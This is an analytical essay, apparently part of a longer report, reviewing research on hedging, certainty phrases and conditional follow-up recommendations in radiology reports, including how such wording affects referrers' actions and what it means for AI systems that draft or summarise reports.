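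Callen and colleagues expected more experienced radiologists to hedge less. They tested this on the 20 radiologists who had each read at least 1% of the reports, and whose experience ranged from less than one year to 41 years. The more experienced ones hedged slightly more (correlation 0.19), but this could easily be chance (p = 0.44). With only 20 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so senior radiologists are unlikely to hedge much less than junior ones and might hedge somewhat more.

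### What the counts pick up

To check the software, two radiologists who did not know how it worked read samples of 453 and 931 impressions and marked those in which the writer expressed uncertainty or hedged. The first agreed with the software on 88% of the reports it had flagged, and the second on 68%. The two agreed with each other on 84% of the reports they both read.

So the software flags roughly what a human reader would call uncertain. But the instructions combined uncertainty and hedging in a single question, so a reader would give the same mark to a careful explanation of why an X-ray can't distinguish pneumonia from collapsed lung and to an evasive "cannot exclude pneumonia". We can therefore learn very little from the agreement about how many of the flagged reports were evasive. Flagged impressions were also longer, with a median of 36 words against 28. This could be because longer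 texts have more chances to contain a listed word, or because unclear cases take more explaining.

The measured rate of hedging depends heavily on which phrases a study counts. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* counted 16 phrases and found at least one in 37% of 5,598 abdominal reports from July to September 2016, well below the 54% that Callen and colleagues found for abdominal radiologists with a longer list. The shorter list also includes phrases that are hardly hedges, such as "diagnostic of". Radiologists again differed, and among each one's reports with any listed phrase, the share containing a phrase whose meaning doctors generally agree on ranged from 0 to 14%. Whether a trainee had helped to write the report made no significant difference.

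The highest rates come from Farmer, Haas and colleagues (2024), in *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?*, who coded 262 Australian reports on patients with low back pain. They found terms of uncertainty in 66% of X-ray reports, 82% of MRI reports and 92% of CT reports. But these terms included "seen" and "identified" (as in "no fracture seen"), "no evidence of" and even "very mild". Of the 691 uses across their groups of terms, 221 were in the "seen" group and only 56 (8%) were in the groups built around "possible", "may" and "likely". Most of the supposed hedges are conventional ways of describing what a scan shows, and it is unclear how many readers take them as signs of doubt.

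The same study found that radiologists described only 18% of the 1,854 findings that the researchers judged clinically unimportant as benign or normal for the patient's age. They called five of the 174 disc bulges in the MRI reports benign. "There is a disc bulge" may be accurate, but a patient who reads only that sentence could easily conclude that the bulge explains their pain, even though such changes are as common in people without back pain as in people with it. A system that only removed hedges would not fix this problem, because the sentence contains none.

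### Reasons for hedging other than lawsuits

One reason radiologists hedge is that some images show less than others. Cuna, Rathore and colleagues (2024), in *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, studied reports from a small randomised trial in premature babies with suspected necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel inflammation. All the babies had X-rays, and half also had ultrasound scans. Three investigators scored each report's uncertainty from 1 (lowest) to 4. For gas in the bowel wall, a key sign of the disease, the median score was 3 in the X-ray reports and 1 in the ultrasound reports.

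Gas is easier to see on ultrasound than on X-ray, which explains the lower rate of hedging in ultrasound reports better than fear of being sued does. If that fear were the main cause of hedging, the radiologists should have hedged about as much on both kinds of scan, since the babies and the disease were the same and ten of the 22 radiologists read both. The evidence is thin, though, with 113 X-ray reports and 24 ultrasound reports from just 16 babies. The ultrasound reports also followed a standard template more often, which may have made their wording firmer. The radiologists' experience again had no detectable effect on hedging.

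Radiologists may also hedge because they lack information about the patient. In a conference presentation covered by AuntMinnie, Pritesh Patel of the University of Chicago reported that radiologists hedged more when the referrer had given no meaningful reason for the scan. His team had analysed more than 44,000 reports. A white patch on a chest X-ray, for example, suggests pneumonia if the patient has a fever and a cough, but without that information the radiologist may have to list several possibilities.

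AuntMinnie doesn't report how much more radiologists hedged, and the link between vague requests and hedging may not be entirely causal. A referrer who has no idea what is wrong with a patient may write a vague request, and that patient's scan may also be hard to interpret. Callen and colleagues suggest something similar for inpatients, who are sicker and may also prompt vaguer requests. Inpatient reports contained uncertainty terms more often than outpatient reports (40.3% against 28.0%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for specialty and the length of the impression.

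Poor requests are common. Cuna and colleagues cite a study by Lacson and others that compared the requests for 315 CT and MRI scans with the doctors' notes. The requests were incomplete in 81% of cases and conflicted with the notes in 42%. Radiologists who reviewed the cases thought these problems impaired interpretation in 43%. When doubt comes from a poor request, the referrer can do more about it than the radiologist, and teaching the radiologist to write more firmly would only hide the problem.

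### AI drafts without the patient's history

An AI system that receives only the image has less information than a radiologist with a blank request form, who can still open the patient's record or telephone the ward. The system should therefore hedge more than the radiologist. But it may not, because it learns its wording from reports by people who often knew the patient's history.

*MAIRA-2* (2024), which describes a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, explains how much of a report depends on context beyond the current image. A report should answer the referrer's question, and models write better reports when developers give them the reason for the scan. Radiologists also compare scans, and about 40% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports, refer to an earlier scan.

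A model trained on such reports without the earlier scans can learn to write comparisons anyway. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) gives examples in which a model trained without clinical history made comparisons for patients who had no previous scan. This kind of over-specification is serious because a referrer who reads that fluid around the lung is "unchanged" will probably take it to be an old problem, when it might be new and urgent.

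Missing history can therefore make radiologists hedge more but make a model invent facts. It could also make a model's hedges unreliable. If radiologists wrote "may represent pneumonia" when they had no history and "pneumonia" when they knew about the fever, a model that never saw the history could not learn the difference. It would probably imitate the mixture, and its hedges would then be a poor guide to how much information it had. Neither paper tests this directly, but a developer could by giving a model the same images with and without the history and comparing the hedges.

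The obvious remedy is to supply the history, and Patel proposed software that would assemble it from the patient's record. Language models can now do this fairly well. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, wrote histories for 200 patients. These histories included the main cancer diagnosis, worsening symptoms and relevant surgery more often than the original requests did. UCSF Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology* describes a 2026 study in which 20 radiologists rated the best models' histories as more comprehensive and more factual than the referrers' own. The next step is to find out whether radiologists and drafting models hedge less, and more accurately, when they have such a history. The history is itself an AI summary, so if it omits doubt expressed in the notes, the report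 will omit it too.

### How the MIT method compares phrases with outcomes

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) examined whether findings that radiologists described as "likely" were usually real, which a count of the word can't show. The team collected 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, each paired with a report on a CT scan of the same patient within 12 hours. They treated the CT report as correct because CT shows more detail. A language model extracted each condition and the phrase attached to it. On a sample the team had labelled by hand, it was 97% accurate for X-ray reports and 91% accurate for CT reports.

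The method has four steps:

1. Turn each phrase into a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 100%. The curves come from a survey of 142 radiologists. According to MIT, most of the curve for "consistent with" lies between 90% and 100%, while "may represent" is a broad hump centred on about 50%.
2. Divide the scale into 100 equal bins and spread each report across them according to its curve. A report with "may represent" adds a lot of weight to the bins near 50% and very little to those near 10% or 90%.
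3. For each bin, work out the weighted share of patients who had the disease on CT, and compare it with the probability the bin stands for.
4. Calculate how much the overall error would change if the radiologist replaced one phrase with another, for every pair of phrases. Then search for the set of replacements that reduces the error most without changing the radiologist's overall mix of phrases too much.

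In symbols, let w be the weight that report n gives to bin m, and let y be 1 if the CT showed the disease and 0 if it did not. The observed rate in the bin is

r = Σ(w × y) / Σw,

where both sums run over all the reports. If g is the average stated probability within the bin and p is the bin's share of the total weight, the overall calibration error is the sum of p × |r − g| across the bins. The replacements in the fourth step can be partial, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe", but the team chose settings that favour replacing a phrase completely.

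### Overconfidence and underconfidence by condition

Wang and colleagues call radiologists underconfident when a disease turns up more often than their words imply, and overconfident when it turns up less often. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and overconfident about infection and oedema (fluid in the lungs). Under the recommendations from their method, a radiologist reporting oedema would write "may" instead of "present" or "likely".

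The paper's advice on atelectasis is inconsistent. In the main text, the recommendation is to replace "absent" with "may", but in a caption it is to replace "present" with "may". The main text is probably right, because correcting underconfidence means raising the stated probability, and only replacing "absent" would do that. If so, the problem was more that radiologists ruled out atelectasis too firmly than that they hedged too much about it.

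Some of these errors may not be the radiologists' fault. CT can reveal small areas of collapse that are invisible on an X-ray, and oedema can clear within hours if the patient is treated between the two scans. The 2,662 pairs came from the records of about 70,000 people. These patients were unusual, because doctors are more likely to order a CT scan soon after an X-ray when a patient is very ill or the X-ray is hard to interpret. Radiologists might be better calibrated on ordinary cases.

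Wang and colleagues also report that radiologists were generally underconfident with weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with strong ones such as "likely". This finding deserves more suspicion, because the method tends to produce the pattern by itself. For example, a radiologist might only ever write "maybe" and be right exactly half the time. Wang and colleagues suggest a symmetrical hump centred on 50% as a possible probability curve for this word. The average probability is 31% in the half of the hump below 50% and 69% in the half above. But both halves contain the same patients, so the observed rate is 50% in each. The radiologist would appear underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end, with an average error of about 19 percentage points, even though the word fits the outcomes perfectly.

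Real radiologists use many phrases, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The comparison between conditions is probably more reliable because the method uses the same curves for all of them.

The recommended replacements reduced the calibration error on the half of the data held out for testing. Replacing "absent" with "may" for every patient brings the average stated probability closer to the truth, but it tells the reader nothing new about which patients have the disease, and the report may distinguish patients with the disease from those without it less well than before. The study did not test whether radiologists would accept the advice or manage to follow it. A developer could make an AI system follow it automatically, but the system would need its own calibration curves and outcome data.

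### Teaching radiologists to write more firmly

The hospital in Karachi was more direct and told its radiologists which phrases to prefer. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* covers 40 consecutive CT and MRI reports from December 2021, before any teaching, and another 50 from a month after each of two teaching sessions. The first session, in February 2022, was for all residents, fellows and senior radiologists, and a shorter one followed in September 2023. The table shows the number of certainty phrases, with the average per report in brackets.

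| Type of phrase | Before teaching | After first session | After second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability, such as "likely" | 23 (0.58) | 19 (0.38) | 26 (0.52) |
| Intermediate, such as "possible" | 52 (1.30) | 26 (0.52) | 28 (0.56) |
| Low probability, such as "unlikely" | 7 (0.18) | 2 (0.04) | 3 (0.06) |
| All | 82 (2.05) | 47 (0.94) | 57 (1.14) |

The share of high-probability phrases rose because intermediate phrases fell by more than half, not because radiologists used more high-probability phrases per report. The researchers believe that definite statements replaced the intermediate phrases, but the counts alone do not show whether a radiologist who would once have written "possible abscess" now wrote "abscess" or did not mention an abscess.

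The study also treats a fall in low-probability phrases as progress towards greater confidence. This confuses the probability of a disease with the radiologist's certainty. "Very unlikely" is a fairly confident statement that the disease is absent, and "unlikely" is one of the phrases that doctors understand best.

The researchers never checked the firmer reports against final diagnoses. They used small samples and no comparison group, and the diseases and the radiologists' experience differed between samples. They also excluded reports on scans with significant artefacts or incomplete coverage, which give radiologists the most reason to hedge. The study therefore shows, at best, that teaching can change how radiologists write.

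Studies can also check accuracy. The Karachi researchers cite a project in which Unsdorfer and colleagues introduced a standard template for ultrasound scans of children's appendixes and afterwards reported more definite results, with no loss of accuracy. That is much better evidence for firmer wording than a change in the number of hedging phrases.

### Separating justified hedges from defensive ones

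Counting hedging words can miss large differences between hedges. Callen and colleagues recorded only whether a report contained at least one hedging term, so they would have put "most likely a cyst" and "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" in the same category. Referrers seem to treat the two very differently. According to Farmer and colleagues, Rosenkrantz's survey put the likelihood of follow-up imaging at 46% for the shorter version and 75% for the longer one. If the radiologist had no reason to suspect a tumour, the longer hedge would lead to many extra scans without telling the referrer anything useful.

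To find out whether a hedge was justified, researchers need the final diagnoses of a group of patients whose reports used it. A radiologist who writes "possible appendicitis" about one patient is not wrong just because that patient turns out to be healthy. But if only 2% of patients whose reports use that wording have appendicitis, the radiologist should have written something much closer to "no".

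The Bangkok study by Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues comes closest to this kind of test. Re-reading could resolve 33 of the 152 indeterminate reports, so the hedges in those look unnecessary, but the doubt in the rest was real. If a hospital told its radiologists to halve their hedging, they would have to remove many justified hedges too, because less than a quarter were unnecessary.

Even this test cannot identify defensive hedges. It shows that 33 reports expressed more doubt than the findings supported, but the radiologists may have written them that way out of habit, carelessness or fear of a lawsuit. To distinguish these reasons, researchers would have to ask the radiologists privately how likely they thought appendicitis was and compare the answers with their reports. What the referrer does after reading the report matters more to the patient than why the radiologist hedged.

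## Patient records after vague and conditional reports

Hospital records show what referrers did after reading a report. The best-known study of this kind is about how radiologists word their advice rather than their diagnoses. A conditional recommendation, such as "CT if clinically indicated", leaves the decision to the referrer. An absolute one, such as "CT is recommended", has no such condition.

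Harvey, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate*, searched the reports of all 29,138 outpatient chest X-rays taken at a Massachusetts teaching hospital in 2008. They found 1,316 that recommended a chest CT, 519 conditionally and 797 absolutely. Within 90 days, 45.8% of the conditional group and 67.8% of the absolute group had the scan. The researchers then checked each CT for an abnormality matching the one on the X-ray, and counted it as clinically relevant if it needed treatment or more tests. The two groups did not differ significantly in relevant findings (P = .16) or in cancer (P = .08).

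If referrers had scanned the conditional group at the absolute rate, about 114 more of the 519 patients would have had a CT. In a companion paper, according to AuntMinnie's *Chest CT referrals from x-ray yield high rate of abnormalities* (2014), 41.4% of 691 follow-up CTs from the same set of X-rays showed something clinically relevant, and 8.1% led to a new, biopsy-proven cancer diagnosis. At those rates, the 114 extra scans would have turned up 47 relevant findings, including nine cancers. That would be a lot to miss at one hospital in one year because of a few words like "if clinically indicated".

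### Were the missing scans missed chances?

The estimate assumes that the wording caused the gap, but nobody randomised the wording. A radiologist who sees a distinct lump probably writes "CT is recommended", and one who sees a faint shadow that may be overlapping blood vessels writes "consider CT". Referrers might order CT for more of the patients with distinct lumps because those findings are more alarming, whatever the wording.

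The similar yield of the scans counts against this objection but doesn't rule it out. Weaker findings on X-ray should have led to fewer discoveries on CT, but a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. If about 8% of the scans found cancer overall, a P value of .08 corresponds to a gap of roughly four percentage points, such as 9% in one group and 5% in the other.

In an earlier analysis of the same X-rays, *Effect of Recommendation Phrasing on Yield and Compliance of Radiologist-recommended Chest CT*, Vartanians, Alkasab and colleagues (2011) left out patients with a previous CT. They found significant abnormalities in 176 of 476 scans (37%) after direct recommendations and 77 of 233 (33%) after conditional ones. Given the sample sizes, the true yield after direct recommendations could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points lower to 11 points higher than after conditional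 ones. So the radiologists may have reserved the firmer wording for somewhat riskier patients.

A harder problem is that the yield is known only for patients who had the scan. Referrers may have picked the right patients to scan, because they know things the radiologist doesn't, such as whether a patient smokes or has just recovered from pneumonia.

Suppose, using made-up but realistic numbers, that 104 of the 519 patients in the conditional group (20%) had a relevant abnormality. Referrers scanned about 238 of the 519, and if they chose well, 79 of those (33%) might have had one. That leaves 25 abnormalities among the 281 patients who weren't scanned (9%), so scanning another 114 of them would find about ten. If the referrers had chosen no better than chance, the same 114 scans would find about 38. The published figures are equally consistent with both scenarios.

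Researchers could tell them apart by following the unscanned patients for several years and counting later cancers. A trial could also randomise the wording in borderline cases, though some radiologists might object to giving advice they had not chosen.

Delay explains little of the gap. Vartanians and colleagues counted scans over a whole year and still found rates of 73% and 53%, so most patients in the conditional group who had no CT in the first three months did not get one later. In a comparison group whose X-ray reports had not recommended a CT, 32% had one within a year, so some scans in the other groups were presumably unrelated to the radiologist's advice too. On the other hand, the hospital's records missed any scans that patients had elsewhere.

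### What doctors wrote in the charts

White, Aronson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, went further and read the patients' notes. They collected 598 recommendations from 2018 for primary care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They first looked only for a record of the recommended test or appointment, much as Harvey and colleagues had done. By this measure, 52% of conditional recommendations and 76% of unconditional ones had been followed.

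They then searched the notes for the rest, and also counted a recommendation as settled if the doctor had recorded a reason for not following it, or if the patient had refused or died. The rates rose to 81.9% and 89.7%, so the gap shrank to about 8 points. For 40 conditional recommendations (23%), the doctor had judged the action unnecessary, often because the stated condition did not apply, as when a repeat scan was advised only for smokers and the patient didn't smoke. Doctors judged the action unnecessary for only 5 unconditional recommendations (1%).

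This makes the loss of 114 scans look less alarming. If two thirds of the gap at Harvey's hospital also came from deliberate decisions, fewer than 40 of those scans would need another explanation. That is a guess, because the two hospitals had different patients and doctors, and White and colleagues accepted any documented reason without judging whether it was good.

The remaining 8 points are more worrying. In 10% of conditional cases, the notes contained no agreed plan for dealing with the finding, compared with 2% of unconditional cases. When doctors did make a plan, they failed to order or schedule the follow-up about equally often in both groups (around 7%). The remaining gap therefore comes entirely from cases where nobody seems to have decided anything, which is consistent with vague advice leaving referrers unsure what to do. But the records would look the same if a doctor decided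 against a scan and did not write it down, and conditional advice probably makes that more likely.

White and colleagues recommend avoiding vague conditions in particular, but their figures only weakly support this. Recommendations with vague wording such as "consider" were settled 83.3% of the time, about the same as those with a simple factual condition such as smoking (82.3%). The lowest rate, 77.4%, was for conditions that required substantial clinical judgment, but there were only 31 of these.

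In the study, test and appointment data alone could confirm 85.3% of settled unconditional recommendations but only 63.2% of settled conditional ones. Software that tracked follow-up using only those data would report many sensible decisions as failures, and a hospital might then press its radiologists to drop helpful conditions.

### Where other studies agree

Kavandi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Affecting Adherence to Outpatient Radiology Report Recommendations*, examined 255 CT, ultrasound and MRI reports from three weeks in March 2019. Referrers arranged the recommended imaging in 166 cases (65%). Of these, 148 (89%) followed nonconditional recommendations and 18 followed conditional ones; 138 (83%) followed strongly worded recommendations. The 89% and 83% are shares of the completed scans, not completion rates. If most recommendations were strong and unconditional, both figures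 would be high even if wording had no effect.

Working backwards from the reported P value of .008 suggests that about 40 of the 255 recommendations were conditional. By this rough estimate, referrers followed about 45% of the conditional recommendations and 69% of the others, very close to the result for chest X-rays.

| Source | What counted as follow-up | Conditional | Absolute or unconditional |
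|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | CT within 90 days | 45.8% | 67.8% |
| Vartanians and colleagues | CT within a year | 53% | 73% |
| Kavandi and colleagues | recommended imaging | about 45% (reconstructed) | about 69% (reconstructed) |
| White and colleagues, before reading notes | recommended test or visit | 52% | 76% |
| White and colleagues, after reading notes | action, or documented reason for none | 81.9% | 89.7% |

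The first two rows describe the same X-rays, so they are not independent. Still, conditional advice seems to go with a drop of 20 to 25 points in completed tests at more than one place. The only study that examined the reasons for the drop could explain most of it.

Some studies have found no link between a report's wording and follow-up. Applied Radiology's *Snapshot study* describes research at a hospital in Washington, D.C., where neither the type nor the strength of a recommendation correlated with whether referrers carried it out. Health Imaging's *Not so fast* covers a study by Aymer Al-Mutairi and colleagues of 250 outpatient reports, 92 of which had not led to timely follow-up. Phrases such as "cannot exclude" and "possibly" were as common in those 92 reports as in the rest.

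Al-Mutairi's result does not really contradict the others, because the phrases expressed doubt about the finding, not about what to do next. A report of "possible tumour, CT recommended" leaves no doubt about the next step. The phrases also included "unlikely", which should often lead to less follow-up than "cannot exclude", so opposite effects might have cancelled out.

Wording can only be part of the problem, since about a third of patients with absolute recommendations in the chest X-ray study had no CT within 90 days. *Assessment of the Response to Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography Report Recommendations* (Alsharif, Alasaad and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors at a hospital in Jeddah had not carried out 278 of 523 recommendations (53%). In 70 of these cases the doctors had ordered a different test or already had the result, so the share without an answer was nearer 40%. The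 records gave no reason for 199 of the 278. The researchers did not classify the wording of the recommendations, so the study does not show whether clearer reports would have helped.

Other differences between patients can affect follow-up as much as wording appears to. *Factors Affecting Adherence to Recommendations for Additional Imaging of Incidental Findings* reports that, among patients with a primary care doctor at the same institution, 66.7% of outpatients had the recommended imaging, compared with 36.0% of inpatients. If radiologists use more conditional wording for inpatients, whose own doctors know much more about them, part of this gap will look like an effect of wording in any comparison that ignores the setting.

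Doctors may not notice how often they leave advice unfollowed. In a French survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, 86% said they often or always followed recommendations for more imaging, and 55.7% said they copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word. A condition in the conclusion can therefore reach later readers who don't know whether anyone has checked it. An AI summary could also copy the condition without showing whether it was checked, or could shorten "CT if clinically indicated" to "CT recommended", which turns conditional advice into an instruction.

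How recommendations are delivered also matters. White and colleagues found that 88.6% of recommendations in the report's dedicated field were settled, compared with 63.6% of those elsewhere. The UK's national safety investigation led in 2019 to a call for work on the risk from failed communication. According to McCoubrie, the concern was whether reports reached referrers and prompted action, so the investigation is poor evidence about hedging.

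### Software that asks for a clear recommendation

A hospital can try to prevent unclear advice before it reaches the referrer. Guenette, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention*, first classified what makes recommendations unclear at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of the Mass General Brigham network. A complete recommendation names the type of scan, when to do it and why. The researchers then defined four possible faults, and one recommendation can have several of them:

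- ambiguous wording, such as "MRI could be performed" or "as clinically indicated"
- an explicit condition, such as "if earlier scans are unavailable"
- more than one type of scan, such as "CT or MRI"
- a suggestion that the referrer should have ordered a different test in the first place

These definitions differ from Harvey's. "CT as clinically indicated" would be a conditional recommendation in the chest X-ray study, but Guenette and colleagues would call it ambiguous. Their scheme at least gave consistent results. Two radiologists separately applied it to 247 recommendations and agreed more than 94% of the time on every item.

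The software, introduced from October 2019, requires the radiologist to enter the scan, the time frame and the reason. It then emails the referrer and places a notice in their electronic inbox. Its use was voluntary. To see whether advice became clearer, the researchers had one radiologist score 336 consecutive recommendations from each of three periods.

| Feature of the recommendation | October 2019 | April 2021 | April 2022 |
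|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the report or the software | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| Complete in the report itself | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| Ambiguous wording in the report | 59% | 64% | 55% |
| Explicit condition in the report | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| More than one type of scan | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Completeness more than tripled, but much of the improvement came from the form rather than the reports. Ambiguous wording barely changed. Even among the 124 recommendations that radiologists entered in the software in 2022, 29% had ambiguous wording in the matching report. The referrer could receive a message requesting a brain MRI within two weeks and a report saying that an MRI "could be performed". An AI summary that drew only on the report would pass on the vaguer version, and it could not include a time frame that the radiologist had entered only in the software.

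The evidence is also mixed on whether stating a time frame helps. Guenette and colleagues cite research in which recommendations with a time frame were three times as likely to be carried out. But White and colleagues found that 79.6% of recommendations with an explicit time frame were settled, compared with 91.6% of those without one. This is probably because radiologists gave time frames mainly for scans that were due much later, which are easier to forget. A fair test would compare recommendations with and without a time frame for scans due at the same time.

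A compulsory field could also encourage false precision. A radiologist who thinks anything from three to nine months would be fine may have to choose six, and the referrer might think the answer is more exact than it is. Drafting software raises this risk because a language model can fill every field whether or not the evidence supports an answer.

A later study used 7.5 million reports from 2015 to 2022 to compare the Brigham with Massachusetts General Hospital, which had no such programme. According to Mass General Brigham's *New System of Care Improves Imaging Follow-Up and Reduces Diagnostic Errors*, recommendations for more imaging fell by 44% at the Brigham, while the share that researchers judged actionable rose from 5.5% to 42.3%. Actionable recommendations therefore became about four times as common per report. AuntMinnie's *Interventions help reduce wasteful additional imaging recommendations*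 reports that the actionable share at Massachusetts General barely changed, from 15.0% to 13.8%. Harvey's patients had their X-rays at Massachusetts General, so the 2015 paper evidently did not change much by itself.

Referrers had performed or scheduled 84.7% of the actionable recommendations at the Brigham and 59.6% at Massachusetts General. We can't attribute the whole difference to clearer wording, because the Brigham also employed staff to track and schedule scans, and showed radiologists how often they made recommendations compared with their colleagues. The radiologists may also have stopped recommending the least useful scans, which referrers would have been the most likely to skip. It is more important to know whether the 44% fall led to missed cancers, but the published figures on recommendations do not show this.

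Referrers usually accepted radiologists' advice when software asked them directly whether they agreed. In *Predictors of Physician Agreement With Radiologist-Recommended Follow-up Imaging*, Flash, Lynch and colleagues (2024) found that referrers agreed with 88.6% of 9,406 recommendations sent this way. The most common objection was that the scan was not clinically relevant. Radiologists chose which recommendations to send, so the rate for all of their advice may be lower. But asking for a yes or no at least separates a considered refusal from an oversight, which is hard for researchers to do from old records.

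### Extra tests and treatment after doubtful reports

Conditional advice seems to lead to fewer tests, but doubt about a diagnosis can lead to more tests or to treatment. In the Bangkok appendicitis series, half of the needless operations followed indeterminate reports, though those scans were also harder to interpret.

Small studies of suspected pulmonary embolism show how differently doctors respond to an unclear result. *Experience with a Perfusion-Only Screening Protocol for Evaluation of Pulmonary Embolism* describes a hospital's use of scans that map blood flow through the lungs during a COVID-19 surge. Eleven patients had indeterminate results. Doctors gave blood thinners to four of them without further imaging, although an earlier test had found a clot in one of the four. They sent another patient home untreated. The other six had more imaging, which found lung clots in two, and the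 remaining four did not receive blood thinners.

Those four negative scans resolved a real doubt and spared the patients a treatment that can cause serious bleeding, so they were not overtesting. An extra test is wasteful when no plausible result would move the patient across the action threshold, or when the radiologist already had enough information to make the test unnecessary. Counting the tests that follow equivocal reports cannot distinguish wasteful tests from useful ones.

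Doctors may also treat patients without settling the doubt. *Clinical and imaging profiles of pulmonary embolism* describes 103 lung scans that had not been read as negative, 12 of which turned out to show no embolism. It reports that doctors gave blood thinners to two thirds of these patients, even though not all of the radiology reports were definitive. A hedged report evidently does not always stop doctors from treating, perhaps because an untreated embolism can kill. The numbers are too small to show whether doctors treated patients with hedged reports less often than those with firm ones.

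Incidental findings, abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, raise the same issue on a larger scale. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a Saudi study, reports that about 35% of patients with such a finding had a documented recommendation for more tests. According to the paper, radiologists may recommend follow-up too often in low-risk cases because of legal worries, and may leave it out when they think a finding is harmless.

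How much a missed scan matters depends on what it would have found. At Massachusetts General, 8.1% of the follow-up chest CTs led to a new cancer diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Lung cancer rates low on chest CT after incidental neck imaging findings* reports a rate below the usual 4–5% for incidental lung nodules, partly because the study included abnormalities that were unlikely to be malignant. A follow-up CT would benefit the patients in that study much less, and a radiologist who wrote "CT is recommended" for both groups would hide a difference that referrers need to know about.

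If 41.4% of the 114 extra CTs for the chest X-ray patients had shown a relevant finding, the other 67 would have exposed patients to radiation and worry without finding anything that needed action. Tarik Alkasab, who worked on the companion paper, still thought that radiologists might be recommending too few CTs, because a 40% yield suggests that some patients just below the radiologists' cut-off would benefit too. His suspicion is reasonable, but the average yield is weak evidence about patients near the cut-off. The 11 chest radiologists varied in how often they recommended CT, from 2.5% to 8.7% of cases, so comparing the yields of those who recommended it often and those who recommended it rarely would be more informative.

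Making every recommendation absolute might not work for long, either. Referrers may act on "CT is recommended" partly because radiologists don't write it every time. McCoubrie describes a similar problem with urgent alerts, citing research in which 46% of emergency reports met the American College of Radiology's criteria for one. If nearly half of reports carry an alert, referrers may start to ignore the alerts. An AI system that turned every "consider CT" into "CT is recommended" could lead referrers to ignore that phrase too, and much faster than any one radiologist could.

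### Harm from reports that were too firm

Follow-up studies are bad at detecting the harm done by false certainty, because they usually start from reports that contain a recommendation. A patient wrongly reported as having no abnormality has no recommendation to track. White and colleagues, for example, examined the 532 reports that had an entry in the recommendations field and left out the other 4,379. The harm from a wrongly reassuring report would appear only later, when someone else discovered a cancer or a clot. So the fact that there is more evidence on vague advice does not show that vagueness is the greater danger.

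A firm report might also cause premature closure, where a doctor stops looking for other explanations once a diagnosis seems to fit. None of these record studies measured this directly. The nearest example comes from *Incidental deep venous thrombosis diagnosed on lower extremity computed tomography*, which follows 13 patients whose leg CTs appeared to show an unexpected clot in a deep vein. Eleven had more imaging, which showed no clot in nine of them.

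Doctors mostly accepted the second result. Seven of the nine patients never received blood thinners, and another stopped after a short course. The ninth received the blood thinner heparin despite a negative ultrasound and then had several bleeds, one of which required a transfusion. The doctor may have held on to the first diagnosis too long, or may have had good reasons to distrust the ultrasound. Either way, the case shows that a false positive can lead to harm. An AI summary that listed "deep vein thrombosis on CT" but omitted the later ultrasound would remove the check that protected the other eight patients.

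The Bangkok figures allow a rough comparison of firm and doubtful reports of appendicitis. About 352 patients had positive reports, and about 17 of them did not have appendicitis. Surgeons operated on nearly everyone with a positive report, so at least nine of the 17 must have had needless operations. Those nine are under 3% of the patients with positive reports, compared with 17% of those with indeterminate ones. Firm positive reports therefore did less harm per patient, mainly because they were usually right. In the few cases where they were wrong, though, the wording gave the surgeon little reason to wait.

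Surgeons still reconsidered some cases after firm negative reports. About five of the 512 patients with negative reports had appendicitis, and the figures imply that surgeons operated on every patient who did.

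## What lawsuits, mock juries and billing rules reward

Radiologists face more malpractice claims for missing a disease than for recommending a scan that turns out to be unnecessary. AuntMinnie's *Study delineates radiologist risk for malpractice claims* (2004) describes 3,231 claims against radiologists in a US network of doctors. Stephen Baker's team attributed 1,752 of them (54%) to failure to diagnose. Their list of causes has no category for unnecessary tests, although a few such claims may be among the 616 they classed as "other".

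A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging explains how this encourages hedging. Anyone who states firmly that a disease is present or absent may be wrong, and may then face a lawsuit or criticism from colleagues. The radiologist says "it's harder to pin me down" after writing "cannot rule out very mild diverticulitis", but admits that this wording is also less useful to the referrer.

This incentive has the same form as the action threshold, with the writer's costs in place of the patient's. Let M be what a missed disease costs the radiologist and F what a false alarm costs, and suppose that mentioning the disease in any form removes the cost of a miss. If the probability of disease is p, leaving it out costs p × M on average, and mentioning it costs (1 − p) × F. A radiologist who cared only about these costs would mention the disease whenever

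p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad for the radiologist as a false alarm, the radiologist has reason to write "cannot exclude" for anything with a probability above 1%. If the patient's own threshold is 10%, warnings between 1% and 10% protect the radiologist without helping the patient. But this calculation assumes that a vague mention spares the radiologist the consequences of a miss, which some lawsuits give reason to doubt.

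### Settlements over vague reports

*Pitfalls of the Vague Radiology Report* (Berlin, 2009) describes seven patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. All seven sued the radiologist, and every case was settled. Berlin thinks most radiologists would call the reports reasonably accurate, but nobody acted on them.

In one case, a 53-year-old man had a chest X-ray during a medical examination for a job. The radiologist saw an ill-defined density in the right lung and called it "probably an artifact, but if indicated, a repeat view is suggested". The man had no further imaging for two years, and by then he had lung cancer. The radiologist and a co-defendant settled for $1 million. The man had no symptoms, so it is hard to see what besides the shadow itself could have "indicated" a repeat X-ray. Berlin objects to conditions like this because they leave a doctor with less training in reading images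 to decide whether an image looks suspicious.

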